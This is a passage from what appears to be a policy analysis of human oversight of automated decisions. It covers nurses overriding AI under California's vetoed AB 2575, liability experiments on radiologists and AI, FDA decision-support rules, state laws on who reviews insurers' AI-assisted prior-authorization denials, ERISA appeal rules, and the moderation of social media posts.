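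Opponents feared that the ban would protect bad decisions. In April, a committee of the Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and social workers, noted that the wording might shield employees from professional accountability. Legislators then added the word "solely" and the reminder about the standard of care. A coalition of physicians, hospitals and health plans still objected in August. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) sets out the coalition's argument that workers could override potentially life-saving outputs without supervision and that hospitals would be liable if they addressed the resulting errors through peer review or discipline.

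The second claim was exaggerated. If a nurse ignored a correct sepsis alert without examining the patient, the hospital could have disciplined her for skipping the examination. Amendments made after the coalition's letter explicitly let the Commissioner consider such other reasons for discipline. The coalition's argument was stronger for cases in which the hospital and the nurse disagree about whether the override itself was good medicine. A hospital might then avoid justified discipline for fear of an investigation.

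According to Holland & Knight's summary of his message, Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical as a test of evidence and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject.

Both objections have some force. Under the bill, the Commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital said it dismissed a nurse because her override was careless, and she said it was because she had overridden the AI at all, the Commissioner could hardly tell which was true without judging her nursing. The word "solely" would also have made it harder for workers to win, because an employer could have defeated a complaint by showing that lateness, for example, had played some part in the dismissal.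 Under California's general whistleblower law, the test is instead whether the protected act was a contributing factor. A new bill could adopt that test and have a panel of clinicians advise the Commissioner.

Without AB 2575, clinicians must rely on narrower protections. California already forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care, but overriding an output is a treatment decision and may not count as a complaint. Starting in July 2027, SB 947, another law that Newsom signed, will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. It could help a nurse whose hospital uses a program to score her overrides as excessive, but it would not help if a manager reviewed the same overrides and disliked them.

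The nurses' union co-sponsored AB 2575, while the California Medical Association and the state's radiologists and pathologists opposed it. Physicians may have seen less need for the protection because they already have the authority to overrule AI recommendations, and those who own practices would have faced complaints as employers.

### Liability for disagreeing and for agreeing

Physicians risk being sued if they override a correct AI output or accept an incorrect one. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) compared these risks in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They gave 1,334 US adults a written account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist's error was the same in every version, but the researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also read the scan and what it had found.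 Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Rejecting a correct AI flag raised the share of people who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer, compared with using no AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, slightly fewer people blamed the radiologist than when no AI was used, but the difference was not statistically significant.

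A radiologist takes a greater legal risk when she dismisses an AI flag than when she looks again at a scan the AI has cleared, because dismissing a flag creates a record that she was warned. She remains responsible for anything that both she and the AI miss, so she has good reason to search the cleared scans. She also has good reason to order follow-up tests for flags she believes are false. Some patients then have biopsies they didn't need, but they seldom sue.

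Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI was wrong, which tended to make them more lenient towards the radiologist. A jury that knows half of a system's flags are false alarms can understand why a radiologist dismissed one. A hospital that tests its AI and keeps the results may therefore protect its physicians as well as its patients. But the participants read a short account on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end before reaching a jury.

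*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment, on treatment rather than missed findings. Each of 2,000 US adults was given one of four versions of a case in which a physician chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. The AI advised either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged how reasonable the decision was.

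When the AI advised standard care, physicians who accepted the advice fared better than those who rejected it. When the AI advised an unusual dose, physicians who rejected it and provided standard care gained no similar protection. This was surprising because *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) had predicted that tort law would discourage physicians from following unusual AI advice. The paper reasoned that a physician is normally liable only for departing from the standard of care, so the safest course is to use AI to confirm what she would have done anyway.

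These findings are more compatible than they first appear. Lawyers and judges start from the standard of care, while the ordinary people in both experiments also counted the AI's advice as evidence of what a sensible physician would do. A physician who departs from both the standard of care and the AI's advice is in the worst position. One who rejects unusual advice and gives ordinary treatment can expect the legal standard to support her, but a jury may be less sympathetic.

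AB 2575 would also have limited how far a developer or hospital could shift blame onto the clinician. Suppose a dosing tool recommends ten times the correct dose, a physician signs the order, and the patient sues the developer. The developer might argue that the physician's failure to override was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the developer's mistake and the injury. If a court agreed, the developer would owe nothing. The bill would have barred this argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool.

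The rule would not have made the physician immune. Defendants could still have presented evidence of her share of the fault, so a jury might have assigned 60 percent to her and 40 percent to the developer. The rule also did not apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians. It would mainly have stopped a company from escaping liability altogether by putting a person at the end of the process.

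California already bars defendants from claiming that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Since the veto, a developer there can still try to blame the clinician for failing to stop the AI. This closely matches Green's worry that a human reviewer lets others escape accountability.

### The FDA's test for software that a clinician can check

US federal law also relies on a clinician's ability to check the AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software if it meets four conditions. First, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. Second, it must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline. Third, it must support a health professional's decisions rather than a patient's. Fourth, the professional must be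 able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its explanation of these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. To meet the last condition, developers should describe the software's purpose and intended patients, explain in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, and summarise the data behind it. The revision kept the requirement of independent review. The 2022 version generally required software to offer a list of options to qualify, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that it meets the other conditions.

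This test covers part of what a reviewer needs to notice an error. It concerns the information a developer supplies, and a developer can satisfy it without knowing anything about the clinic where the software will run. A physician with eight minutes per patient may never open the explanation. Even one who reads it may not benefit, just as citations did not reliably help the dermatologists who used CORA. With a language model, a general account of how it works also does not explain why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

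Software that qualifies for the exemption reaches clinics without FDA review, on the assumption that a professional will examine each recommendation. If the professional can't or doesn't, the patient is protected by neither check. Image-reading AI, like that in the mock lawsuits, does not qualify, so the FDA treats it as a device even though a radiologist reviews every scan.

### Physicians who sign off on the AI's work

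In some newer arrangements, the AI talks to the patient and a physician reviews the result. The physician is then more like an insurer's reviewer than a bedside doctor, because she may know only what the AI has recorded.

Google researchers tested such an arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). A version of AMIE, the system cardiologists oversaw in the trial described earlier, interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It drafted a summary, a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient, which a primary care physician later edited or approved. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other primary care physicians conducted interviews under the same restrictions, and physicians reviewed their drafts too.

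Evaluators rated the AI's interviews and drafts above those of both human groups, and the final decisions after review were also better. Reviewing took physicians less time than a full consultation had taken in the researchers' earlier work. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the clinicians had little practice at taking a history without giving advice, which they are normally allowed to do. The better final decisions also don't prove that the reviewers caught errors, since a reviewer who starts from a better draft can approve it unread and still get a better result. The reviewers' decisions did not affect any employer's target or patient's bill.

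*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits by real patients to a virtual urgent-care service run by Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. The AI interviewed patients by text and proposed a diagnosis and treatment, and a physician then saw the patient by video and decided. Experienced physicians rated 77 percent of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67 percent of the treating physicians'. K Health, which makes the software, funded the study.

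These physicians had full authority to depart from the AI's recommendations and often did, but their decisions were rated lower than the AI's on average. The study can't show that they deliberately overrode good advice, because the researchers did not know whether the physicians had read it. The physicians did better than the AI when the video conversation brought out something the text interview had missed. A physician who signs off without speaking to the patient loses the chance to learn what the interview missed.

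Utah has gone further and let an AI renew some prescriptions itself. In January 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced a pilot with Doctronic, a start-up. For a $4 fee, patients with an existing prescription could ask its system to renew it if the drug was on a list of about 190 common ones. The list excluded injectable drugs and drugs for pain and attention deficit disorder. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system could renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one. To support its application, the company reported that its AI's treatment plans had matched physicians' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Those cases didn't test renewals, and the AI and the physicians could have agreed on a wrong plan.

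The $4 fee leaves little money for review. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour (an invented figure), the fee pays for 96 seconds, before the company covers any other costs. If the physician reviewed only one renewal in 20, the fees from all 20 patients could pay for up to 32 minutes on that file. The physician could then check the patient's history properly, but the other 19 patients would have no reviewer.

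The first 250 reviews serve more to validate the AI than to protect individual patients, and they can detect only fairly common errors. If the AI wrongly renews one prescription in 100, errors are independent and the physicians catch every one, the chance that 250 reviews reveal no errors is 0.99 to the power of 250, or about 8 percent. If the physicians catch only half of the errors, the chance rises to about 29 percent. With one wrong renewal in 500 and perfect reviewers, the chance is about 61 percent, so a class of drugs with a fault that affects 200 in every 100,000 patients would pass more often than not.

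The reviewing physicians also need to be able to say that a class of drugs is not ready for AI renewal. If the company pays them, their employer has a commercial interest in hearing that the class is ready. Bank supervisors wanted validators to have senior backing, which a physician lacks if she can only correct individual renewals. If she reviews a renewal after the pharmacy has filled it, she can phone the patient, but the patient may already have been taking the drug for a week.

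## Can an insurer's own reviewers be independent of its algorithm?

A doctor who reviews coverage requests for an insurer may be free to disagree with its software and still have reasons not to. Her employer chose the software, pays her salary, and pays for the care if she approves it. Recent state laws deal mainly with whether she can decide independently of the software, while older federal rules deal mainly with who decides when a patient appeals a denial.

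### From the request to external review

Suppose a 58-year-old warehouse worker breaks his hip, and his surgeon wants him to spend 20 days in a rehabilitation unit. He has health cover through his employer, so a federal regulation, *Claims procedure* in the government's online code (eCFR), sets the main deadlines. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health-policy research group KFF, describes where AI enters the process.

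1. The hospital asks the insurer for prior authorization, which means approval before treatment. The hospital's own software may write the request from the patient's record.
2. The insurer's software screens the request and may approve it at once. Insurers have long used fixed decision trees for this. Newer systems learn from past claims and predict the coverage decision.
3. If the software does not approve the stay, the request may go to a clinician, who accepts the proposed refusal or overrides it. The plan has 15 days to decide, which it can extend once by up to 15 more, or 72 hours if the case is urgent.
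4. If the plan refuses, it must give the patient specific reasons. It must also supply any internal guideline it relied on, or offer a free copy.
5. The patient has at least 180 days to appeal to the plan, where a different person decides. A plan with one level of appeal has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours in an urgent case. The patient may use AI to write the appeal.
6. If the plan still refuses, the patient can seek external review by an organisation independent of the plan. The Affordable Care Act created this option for everyone with private coverage.

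The insurer's reviewer can stop a denial before the patient hears of it. Once the insurer has sent the denial letter, the decision usually stands unless somebody appeals. The patient can also sue, and the plan can't require more than two internal appeals first.

Insurers also review care during and after treatment. Suppose the plan approved all 20 days, and on day 10 its software predicts the patient will be ready to leave on day 12. Cutting the stay short counts as a new refusal, and the plan must warn him early enough to appeal and get an answer before the cut. If the plan had approved only 12 days and his doctor asked for eight more, that protection would not apply. In an urgent case, the plan would have to answer within 24 hours if the doctor asked at least 24 hours before the approved days ran out. A plan therefore owes its patients less if it approves short stays and waits for requests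 to extend them.

KFF warns that insurers can use AI to sort and decide requests, often without human involvement. It cites a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners that found 84 percent of 93 insurers in 16 states used AI or machine learning. That figure covers many tasks, including programmes for managing chronic disease, so it does not show how many insurers let AI propose refusals.

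### What state laws require of the reviewer

Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) found in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* that the insurance laws states passed this year all allow AI to assist an insurer but not to be the sole basis for denying care. The laws differ in what they require of the human reviewer. Some require only a licensed professional, while others require a clinical peer, meaning a professional in the same or a similar specialty as the clinician who ordered the care. Utah's law also requires the reviewer to exercise independent judgment.

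| State | Who must take part in a medical refusal | Limit on the software | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other health professional, competent in the clinical issues | May not deny, delay or modify care for medical reasons | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| Illinois | A clinical peer, who makes the decision | An automated process may not decide alone | In force |
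| Georgia, SB 444 | A clinical peer, who "participates" in the review | May not issue a refusal before that review or supersede the peer's judgment | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | A physician in the same or a similar specialty, if a physician made the request; otherwise a clinical peer | May not be the sole basis for a refusal, delay or downgrade | AI limit in force since 1 July 2026; reviewer rules apply from 1 January 2027 |
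| Utah, SB 319 | Someone who knows the condition or consults a specialist, and who generally uses independent medical judgment | The reviewer may not rely solely on any other source's recommendations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Washington, SB 5395 | A licensed physician or other health professional | May not be the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care | In force since 11 June 2026, with some parts from 1 January 2027 |
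| Colorado, HB26-1139 | A licensed or regulated professional, competent in the clinical issues, who reviews and approves the refusal | A refusal may not rest solely on AI output | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

A rule that requires only human review can be very weak. Oklahoma's House Bill 3675, still pending in July, would require a "qualified human professional" to review each AI decision. But according to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal-news site, the bill would not require independent judgment or stop the reviewer from relying on the AI's output. A reviewer who read only the software's summary and clicked "agree" would probably comply.

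California already required review by a licensed, competent professional before it regulated AI, according to a bill analysis from the California Assembly. The 2024 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), also requires this person to consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* notes that the law covers insurers' contractors too, so an insurer can't avoid it by hiring another company to do the reviews.

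California's ban on "delay" by software is hard to interpret, but it probably means that software may not put off a decision on its own. Read strictly, the ban could also cover software that approves half of all requests within seconds and sends the rest to a doctor who needs four days, since care for the second group is delayed. But the legislators can hardly have meant to forbid this kind of sorting, because the same law sets conditions for using AI in these reviews.

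Washington State's law, *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), contains nearly the same duty to consider the recommendation, history and circumstances. It also allows algorithms to approve requests but not to refuse care on medical grounds without human review. This protects patients from purely automatic refusals, but it also changes which requests reviewers see. If software approves 8,500 of 10,000 requests and sends the other 1,500 to doctors, the doctors see only requests that the software has proposed refusing. When most of those proposed refusals are correct, a doctor can easily get used to agreeing.

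### A clinical peer, and what the peer must do

An earlier version of Georgia's bill, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, barred AI from being the "sole basis" of a refusal. The final version, *Senate Bill 444* (2026), instead bars software from issuing a refusal until a person conducts a review "in which a clinical peer participates". It became Act 411 on 5 May, according to BillTrack50.

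The final wording requires a specialist peer to take part in each review. But an insurer may now be able to base a refusal entirely on the software's output, provided that the peer took part and did not object. Silverboard and colleagues describe the law as requiring a licensed provider's "review and approval", which is a stronger requirement than the text contains. The act bars software from superseding the peer's judgment but does not mention managers, so it gives a peer who objects less protection from her managers than from the software.

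The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) does require approval. An insurer may not issue a medical refusal based solely on AI output unless a competent professional has reviewed and approved it. This gives the reviewer some standing, because she can block a refusal by withholding her approval, without having to persuade anybody. It resembles the default in the 2011 bank guidance, under which a model with serious faults generally could not be used until the bank had fixed them.

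The act does not regulate what happens after a doctor withholds approval of a refusal. If the insurer can send the file to a colleague, her objection carries less weight. Suppose each doctor has a 50 percent chance of approving a particular wrong refusal, independently of the others, and the insurer asks up to three doctors until one approves. The refusal goes through unless all three reject it, which gives it a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent. A rule that one qualified objection settles the matter in the patient's favour would prevent this, but it would also let through more care that the plan does not owe.

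Iowa has the most detailed rules on expertise. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) requires that a physician's request go to a physician in the same or a similar specialty with the training to treat the condition. The insurer must attest to the reviewer's credentials in writing, and the reviewer must sign a statement of specific reasons. The treating clinician can demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days of the refusal. In a statement published in River Cities' Reader (2026), the Iowa Medical Society called the law a high priority for physicians.

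That conversation may be the most useful of these rights, because it can give the reviewer information missing from the file she and the AI both work from. A surgeon on the phone can tell her that the patient lives alone on the third floor without a lift. But the conversation takes place after the refusal, so it helps only patients whose clinicians find time to ask for it.

Iowa's definition of a qualified reviewer also requires that the insurer or its review company employ or contract with her, so a specialist with no financial tie to them does not qualify. The law thus requires the reviewer to depend on the insurer, both for the first decision and for the appeal. The legislators probably wanted someone the insurer could hold to its procedures, and a reviewer needs to know the plan's terms as well as the medicine.

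### Judgment independent of the AI

Utah is the only state in the table whose law applies the word "independent" to the reviewer's judgment. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) require the reviewer to exercise independent medical judgment and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) interprets "any other source" as including AI. The phrase is broad enough to cover an insurer's guidelines and a manager's advice too. A sponsor of the bill wrote in Deseret News (2026) that medical refusals must not come from "automated screening or unchecked recommendations".

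Under an exception in the law, a reviewer who doesn't know the patient's condition must consult a specialist who does, and then no longer has to exercise independent judgment. This presumably lets a family doctor defer to a cardiologist. But the law does not require the specialist to be independent of the insurer, or to form an opinion before seeing the AI's output. The word "solely" also leaves room to defer to the software, since a reviewer who glances at the file and then follows the software has technically relied on both.

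Stricter bills have had little success. Two Pennsylvania bills would require a clinician to review the records, document the assessment and exercise judgment "independent of AI recommendations" before refusing care, according to Mondaq. The Pennsylvania House set its version aside in May. A Louisiana bill would have required independent judgment, and the draft from the Louisiana Legislature also required the signature of a physician who had personally reviewed the record. The state Senate withdrew the bill on 28 May.

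A doctor who approves 50 proposed refusals in one batch without opening a file would break the law in California and Washington, because she has not considered any patient's history. In Colorado, she would have approved the refusals but hardly reviewed them. In Utah, she would have to claim that she used independent judgment despite knowing nothing about the patients. In Georgia, her employer could argue that she participated. Iowa's rules on the first decision mainly cover who makes it and what the letter contains, and software could draft the letter. The Iowa act lists what the reviewer must consider only for appeals.

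Few patients would discover such a batch. An Iowa letter would show that a properly qualified surgeon had signed it, and a Washington letter must state the credentials of the clinician who oversaw the decision. California requires insurers to give the treating clinician the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. None of these disclosures would show how long the surgeon spent on each file. Colorado requires insurers' AI systems to keep audit logs, which could expose the batch if they record when she opened each file.

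The new acts in Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Utah don't regulate how insurers pay or promote reviewers, or how many files they may assign to each. Utah gives insurers seven calendar days to decide an ordinary request, and Washington gives them three to decide an electronic one. These deadlines limit how long patients wait, but may leave reviewers less time for each file.

### Where state law stops

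Many employees will not benefit from these laws. States can regulate the insurance that some employers buy for their staff, but most workers with coverage through an employer are in self-insured plans, where the employer pays the medical bills itself and hires a company to process the claims. KFF explains that the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs benefit plans that private employers set up, generally exempts self-insured plans from state insurance laws and would probably override state laws on AI in claims review.

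A doctor in Salt Lake City could therefore review two identical requests with the same software and owe independent judgment under Utah law to only one of the patients, because the other patient's employer pays claims itself. Neither patient is likely to know which kind of plan they have, since the same company's name may be on both insurance cards.

Congress could narrow the state laws further. The Trump administration's AI framework recommends federal legislation to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving states their general powers to protect consumers. KFF calls it an open question whether the federal government can displace state protections of this kind. Even if a state lost a rule written specifically for AI, it might keep a rule requiring a physician to make every refusal, because that rule applies whatever software the insurer uses.

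Iowa's reviewer rules apply to every refusal, so they protect a patient whether a learning system or a fixed decision tree proposed it. The state's separate limit on AI covers only "artificial intelligence-based" algorithms and systems. California and Georgia avoided this gap by including other software tools in their AI provisions.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. Under regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, they may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances, and a health professional must review each refusal on medical grounds. Silverboard and colleagues add that the software must take account of the treating physician's recommendations. A 2024 proposal on bias in these plans' use of AI never became final. In Medicaid, the programme for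 people on low incomes, managed-care plans must have "an individual" with appropriate expertise decide on refusals, but the regulations do not mention AI.

Like California's rules, the Medicare Advantage rules specify what the decision must take into account and which profession must review it. As KFF and Silverboard and colleagues summarise them, the rules don't address whether the reviewer gains or loses by disagreeing.

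The government is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, which pays for care directly. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction Model (WISeR) uses AI companies as contractors to decide some prior authorization requests in six states. A contractor's clinicians may face the same conflict as an insurer's, depending on how Medicare pays the company. If refusals raise its income, the company has a reason to prefer clinicians who seldom override the software. A flat fee for each request would remove that incentive but give the company a reason to rush reviews.

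### What the federal rule on appeals requires

ERISA entitles people to a "full and fair review" when a plan refuses a claim. The Department of Labor first set minimum procedures in 1977 and revised them in 2000, long before insurers had language models. For health plans, the current regulation sets several conditions for an appeal:

- The review may not defer to the first decision, and must take account of everything the patient submits, including new evidence.
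- The person who decides may be neither the one who made the first decision nor that person's subordinate.
- If the refusal rests on a medical judgment, the person who decides must consult a health professional with appropriate training and experience in that field of medicine.
- That professional may not be someone whom the plan consulted about the first decision, or a subordinate of such a person.

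The appeal rule is stricter than the bank guidance in one respect, because it bars the first decision-maker from deciding the appeal. The bank guidance let a model's developers do some of the validation if an independent party checked their work. The appeal rule also protects the second reviewer from having to contradict her own boss.

The rule excludes the original reviewer's subordinates from deciding an appeal, but not the reviewer's superiors. A medical director who told his doctors to keep rehabilitation stays short may decide the appeal of a patient whose stay one of them cut, even though his instruction gives him a strong reason to think the refusal was right. He qualifies because he made no decision in that patient's case and does not report to anyone on the review team.

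The regulation can also divide expertise and standing between two people. The decision belongs to a "named fiduciary", the person or body that the plan makes legally responsible for it. The fiduciary need not be a clinician, and must consult one but does not have to follow the advice. By contrast, the 2011 bank guidance called for the same challengers to have both competence and influence.

Some disclosure rules reduce this problem. The plan must identify the medical experts it consulted, even if it did not rely on their advice, and must give the patient relevant records free of charge if he asks. He may discover that the plan's own orthopaedic surgeon supported the longer stay. He could also argue that the software's prediction is a relevant record. For disability benefits, the regulation also requires the plan to explain why it disagreed with its own experts.

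The regulation is also written as if a person made the first decision. If software refused the stay and nobody reviewed the refusal, there is no individual for the rule to exclude from deciding the appeal. The second reviewer may not defer to the plan's first decision, but the regulation doesn't clearly stop them from running the same software again and trusting the new result. KFF notes that the government has not yet explained what "full and fair" means when a plan uses AI.

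A second review is most useful if the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. In an invented example, 100 patients appeal refusals that are all wrong. A reviewer who works from the records might reverse 50, but only 20 if she first sees the confident AI prediction that persuaded her colleague. The Louisiana bill would have addressed some of these cases. If a patient appealed because the insurer had used AI, the bill would have barred the insurer from using AI in any later review of the claim.

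The closest match to the bank standard of independence is a rule in the claims regulation that bars plans from basing decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a person is to support refusing benefits. *Reforming Disability Claim Procedures Under ERISA*, by the consumer group United Policyholders, quotes the Labor Department's explanation that the rule is not limited to people whom the plan hires directly. A plan therefore can't avoid it by hiring a company that then hires the doctor. The rule covers only disability benefits, but separate regulations under the Affordable Care Act apply similar wording to most private health plans.

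This goes further than the EU's AI Act or the GDPR, and it would forbid an openly stated bonus for refusing care. It is less effective against incentives that do not mention refusals. An insurer might pay a doctor for closing 60 files a day, or criticise her for departing too often from the software's predictions, and it could call these measures of productivity and consistency. If the software proposes refusals and justifying an override takes half an hour, both incentives would probably lead to more refusals.

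If a plan breaks the claims regulation, the patient can go to court without finishing the internal appeals. Employers also have a duty to act in their employees' interest and to monitor the companies they hire, but KFF reports that employees' lawsuits accusing employers of neglecting this duty in their health plans have so far failed.

### External reviewers

An external reviewer is more independent of the insurer than any employee can be. The claims regulation lets states run their own review procedures for insured plans as long as the reviewer is not the insurer, the plan, the employer, or an employee or agent of any of them. This separation is stricter than any the bank guidance required. It also spares the reviewer most of the personal consequences of an override, because no manager at the insurer can punish them for it.

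However, like the insurer's own reviewer, she can only reverse individual refusals and can't change the software. Her decision also comes late. By the time she rules in favour of the worker with the broken hip, he may have left the rehabilitation unit weeks earlier or paid for the extra days himself.

### Lawsuits, a settlement and a pledge

The US Department of Labor has invoked the federal rules against one large claims administrator, which KFF does not name. The department alleged that the company automatically denied claims in bulk, without evaluating whether each patient's care was medically necessary under the plan's terms. It argued that this broke both the claims rules and the duty to act in the members' interest. The settlement created a fund to compensate people whose claims the company had wrongly denied.

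The settlement was not a court finding that the allegations were true, and it did not establish how long a doctor would have had to spend on each claim for the denials to be lawful. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, which is a good reason for lawmakers to write rules about denials in general. A conventional program that rejects every claim with a certain billing code can do as much harm as a language model.

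Patients have also brought class actions over particular insurers' algorithms. They argue that the insurers did not assess them individually and kept the algorithms and their training data secret. KFF reported in May 2026 that these cases were still in the courts, so the patients' account of how insurers used the software remains an allegation.

As part of their response to public criticism, dozens of insurers signed a six-part pledge to improve prior authorization, which the Trump administration announced in June 2025. Many committed to having medical professionals review refusals that involve clinical questions. Sausser and Rayasam (2026) reported in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that, a year later, some of the insurers said they would not carry out every part.

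AHIP, the insurers' trade group, responds that health plans have eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations since the announcement, a cut of 11 percent. Dropping a requirement helps patients, because nobody can wrongly refuse a request that the doctor no longer has to make. But the figures don't show whether anyone reviews the remaining requests more carefully. Representative Greg Murphy, a physician who took part in the announcement, told the reporters that the pledge has "no teeth".

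### How many refusals people appeal, and how many they overturn

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. Interpreting it also requires knowing the share of refusals that patients appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, patients appeal 300 of them, and the insurer reverses 150. Its overturn rate is 50 percent, but it has reversed only 1.5 percent of its refusals. We can't tell from the overturn rate how many of the 9,700 unappealed refusals were wrong, because patients choose which refusals to appeal.

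Internal appeals and external reviews also need separate overturn rates. A high internal rate may mean that the first reviewers were careless or that the second were very fair. If external reviewers then reverse many of the refusals upheld on internal appeal, the second reviewers were probably too ready to agree with the first.

Utah's act will make part of this calculation possible. From 2027, insurers there must post on their websites the numbers of approvals, refusals and appeals, as well as how the appeals ended and how long they took on average. The act does not require separate figures for refusals that AI proposed, so readers won't be able to compare those with refusals that a person proposed.

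Washington and Maryland will collect some of the missing information. Washington's insurers must report the percentage of their prior authorization denials that AI helped produce. Since June 2026, Maryland's insurers have had to report their denials every quarter, including the type of service and whether they used AI or another software tool. Maryland's insurance commissioner can investigate an insurer whose denials rise significantly. A sudden rise after an insurer installs new software would be a good reason to investigate, though it could also mean that doctors had begun to request more care that the plan doesn't cover.

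## What power do content moderators have over automated decisions?

Content moderators have no say over a platform's automated decisions unless the platform sends those decisions to them. On social media platforms, software usually removes a post at once, and a person may look at it only if the user complains. In its EU report for the second half of 2025, TikTok stated that its systems had acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. Several US states, by contrast, require a person to take part before an insurer refuses care.

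### The path of a post

Suppose a charity posts a photo that shows women how to check their breasts for lumps. The thresholds below are invented, and platforms differ in the details.

1. A classifier, which is software that sorts posts into categories, estimates the probability that the photo breaks the rule on nudity. Other software may compare the photo with a bank of images that the platform has already banned.
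2. If the probability is above 95 percent, the software removes the photo immediately. If it is between 60 and 95 percent, the photo goes into a queue for a moderator. Below 60 percent it stays up, unless another user reports it.
3. A moderator who finds the photo in her queue can remove it or leave it up, and nobody has to approve her choice. She can't rescue a photo that the software has already removed, because it never enters her queue.
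4. The charity can appeal to the platform. Whoever handles the appeal can reverse the software or the first moderator.
5. If the platform stands by the removal, the charity can go to a court or, in the EU, to an outside dispute body. On Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, it can also ask the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up. A court's order is binding, and Meta has promised to follow the Board's decisions on individual posts. A dispute body can only recommend.

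The engineers and policy staff who choose the thresholds have more influence than anyone else in this sequence. If they lowered the first threshold from 95 to 90 percent, the system would remove every photo scoring 92 without a moderator seeing it.

Appeals do not always reach a person. In September 2026 the Oversight Board decided a case about a video altered with AI to ridicule a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education. Meta had automatically closed a report about the post and then the appeal, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. Meta removed the video for bullying only after the Board became involved.

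### Authority over a post but not over the rule

A moderator has more direct authority over the posts in her queue than the nurses had over sepsis alerts, since they needed a doctor's approval to depart from one. But she has little influence over the policy she applies or the software that fills her queue.

The interview study *Commercial Content Moderation* (Roberts, 2016) described a moderator at a large US platform who objected to its policy on blackface, which the company did not treat as hate speech by default. He raised this repeatedly at weekly meetings with the policy staff, who let him speak every time but never changed the policy. By the standard of the 2011 bank guidance, under which actual changes were evidence of influence, he had no influence.

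Overturning decisions on individual posts may not stop software from repeating the mistake, as the Oversight Board found in a 2022 case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. A Meta reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a database of banned images, and software then removed posts that matched it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 percent won, but Meta left the cartoon in the database, so the software kept removing it until the case reached the Board. Tracking overrides, as the 2011 guidance for banks recommended, would almost certainly have revealed the error.

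Many moderators work for contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied moderators to Meta. A contractor's moderator who thinks the classifier misreads a dialect has to convince a team leader, who then decides whether to raise it with the client. The client pays the contractor to apply its rules, so the contractor gains little from disputing them.

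The client can also end the contract. Meta did so abruptly in February 2026, which left more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Annotators label data and may not moderate posts, but a moderation contractor with one dominant client faces the same risk. Moderators in Kenya have had to go to court to establish whom they can hold responsible. In 2024 the country's Court of Appeal allowed moderators who had worked for the contractor Sama to sue Meta too, despite Meta's objection that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it.

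### What an accuracy score rewards

Newton (2019), in The Verge's *The Trauma Floor*, described how a contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, measured the accuracy of Facebook moderators. Auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions every week and counted a decision as accurate if they agreed with it. The target was 95 percent.

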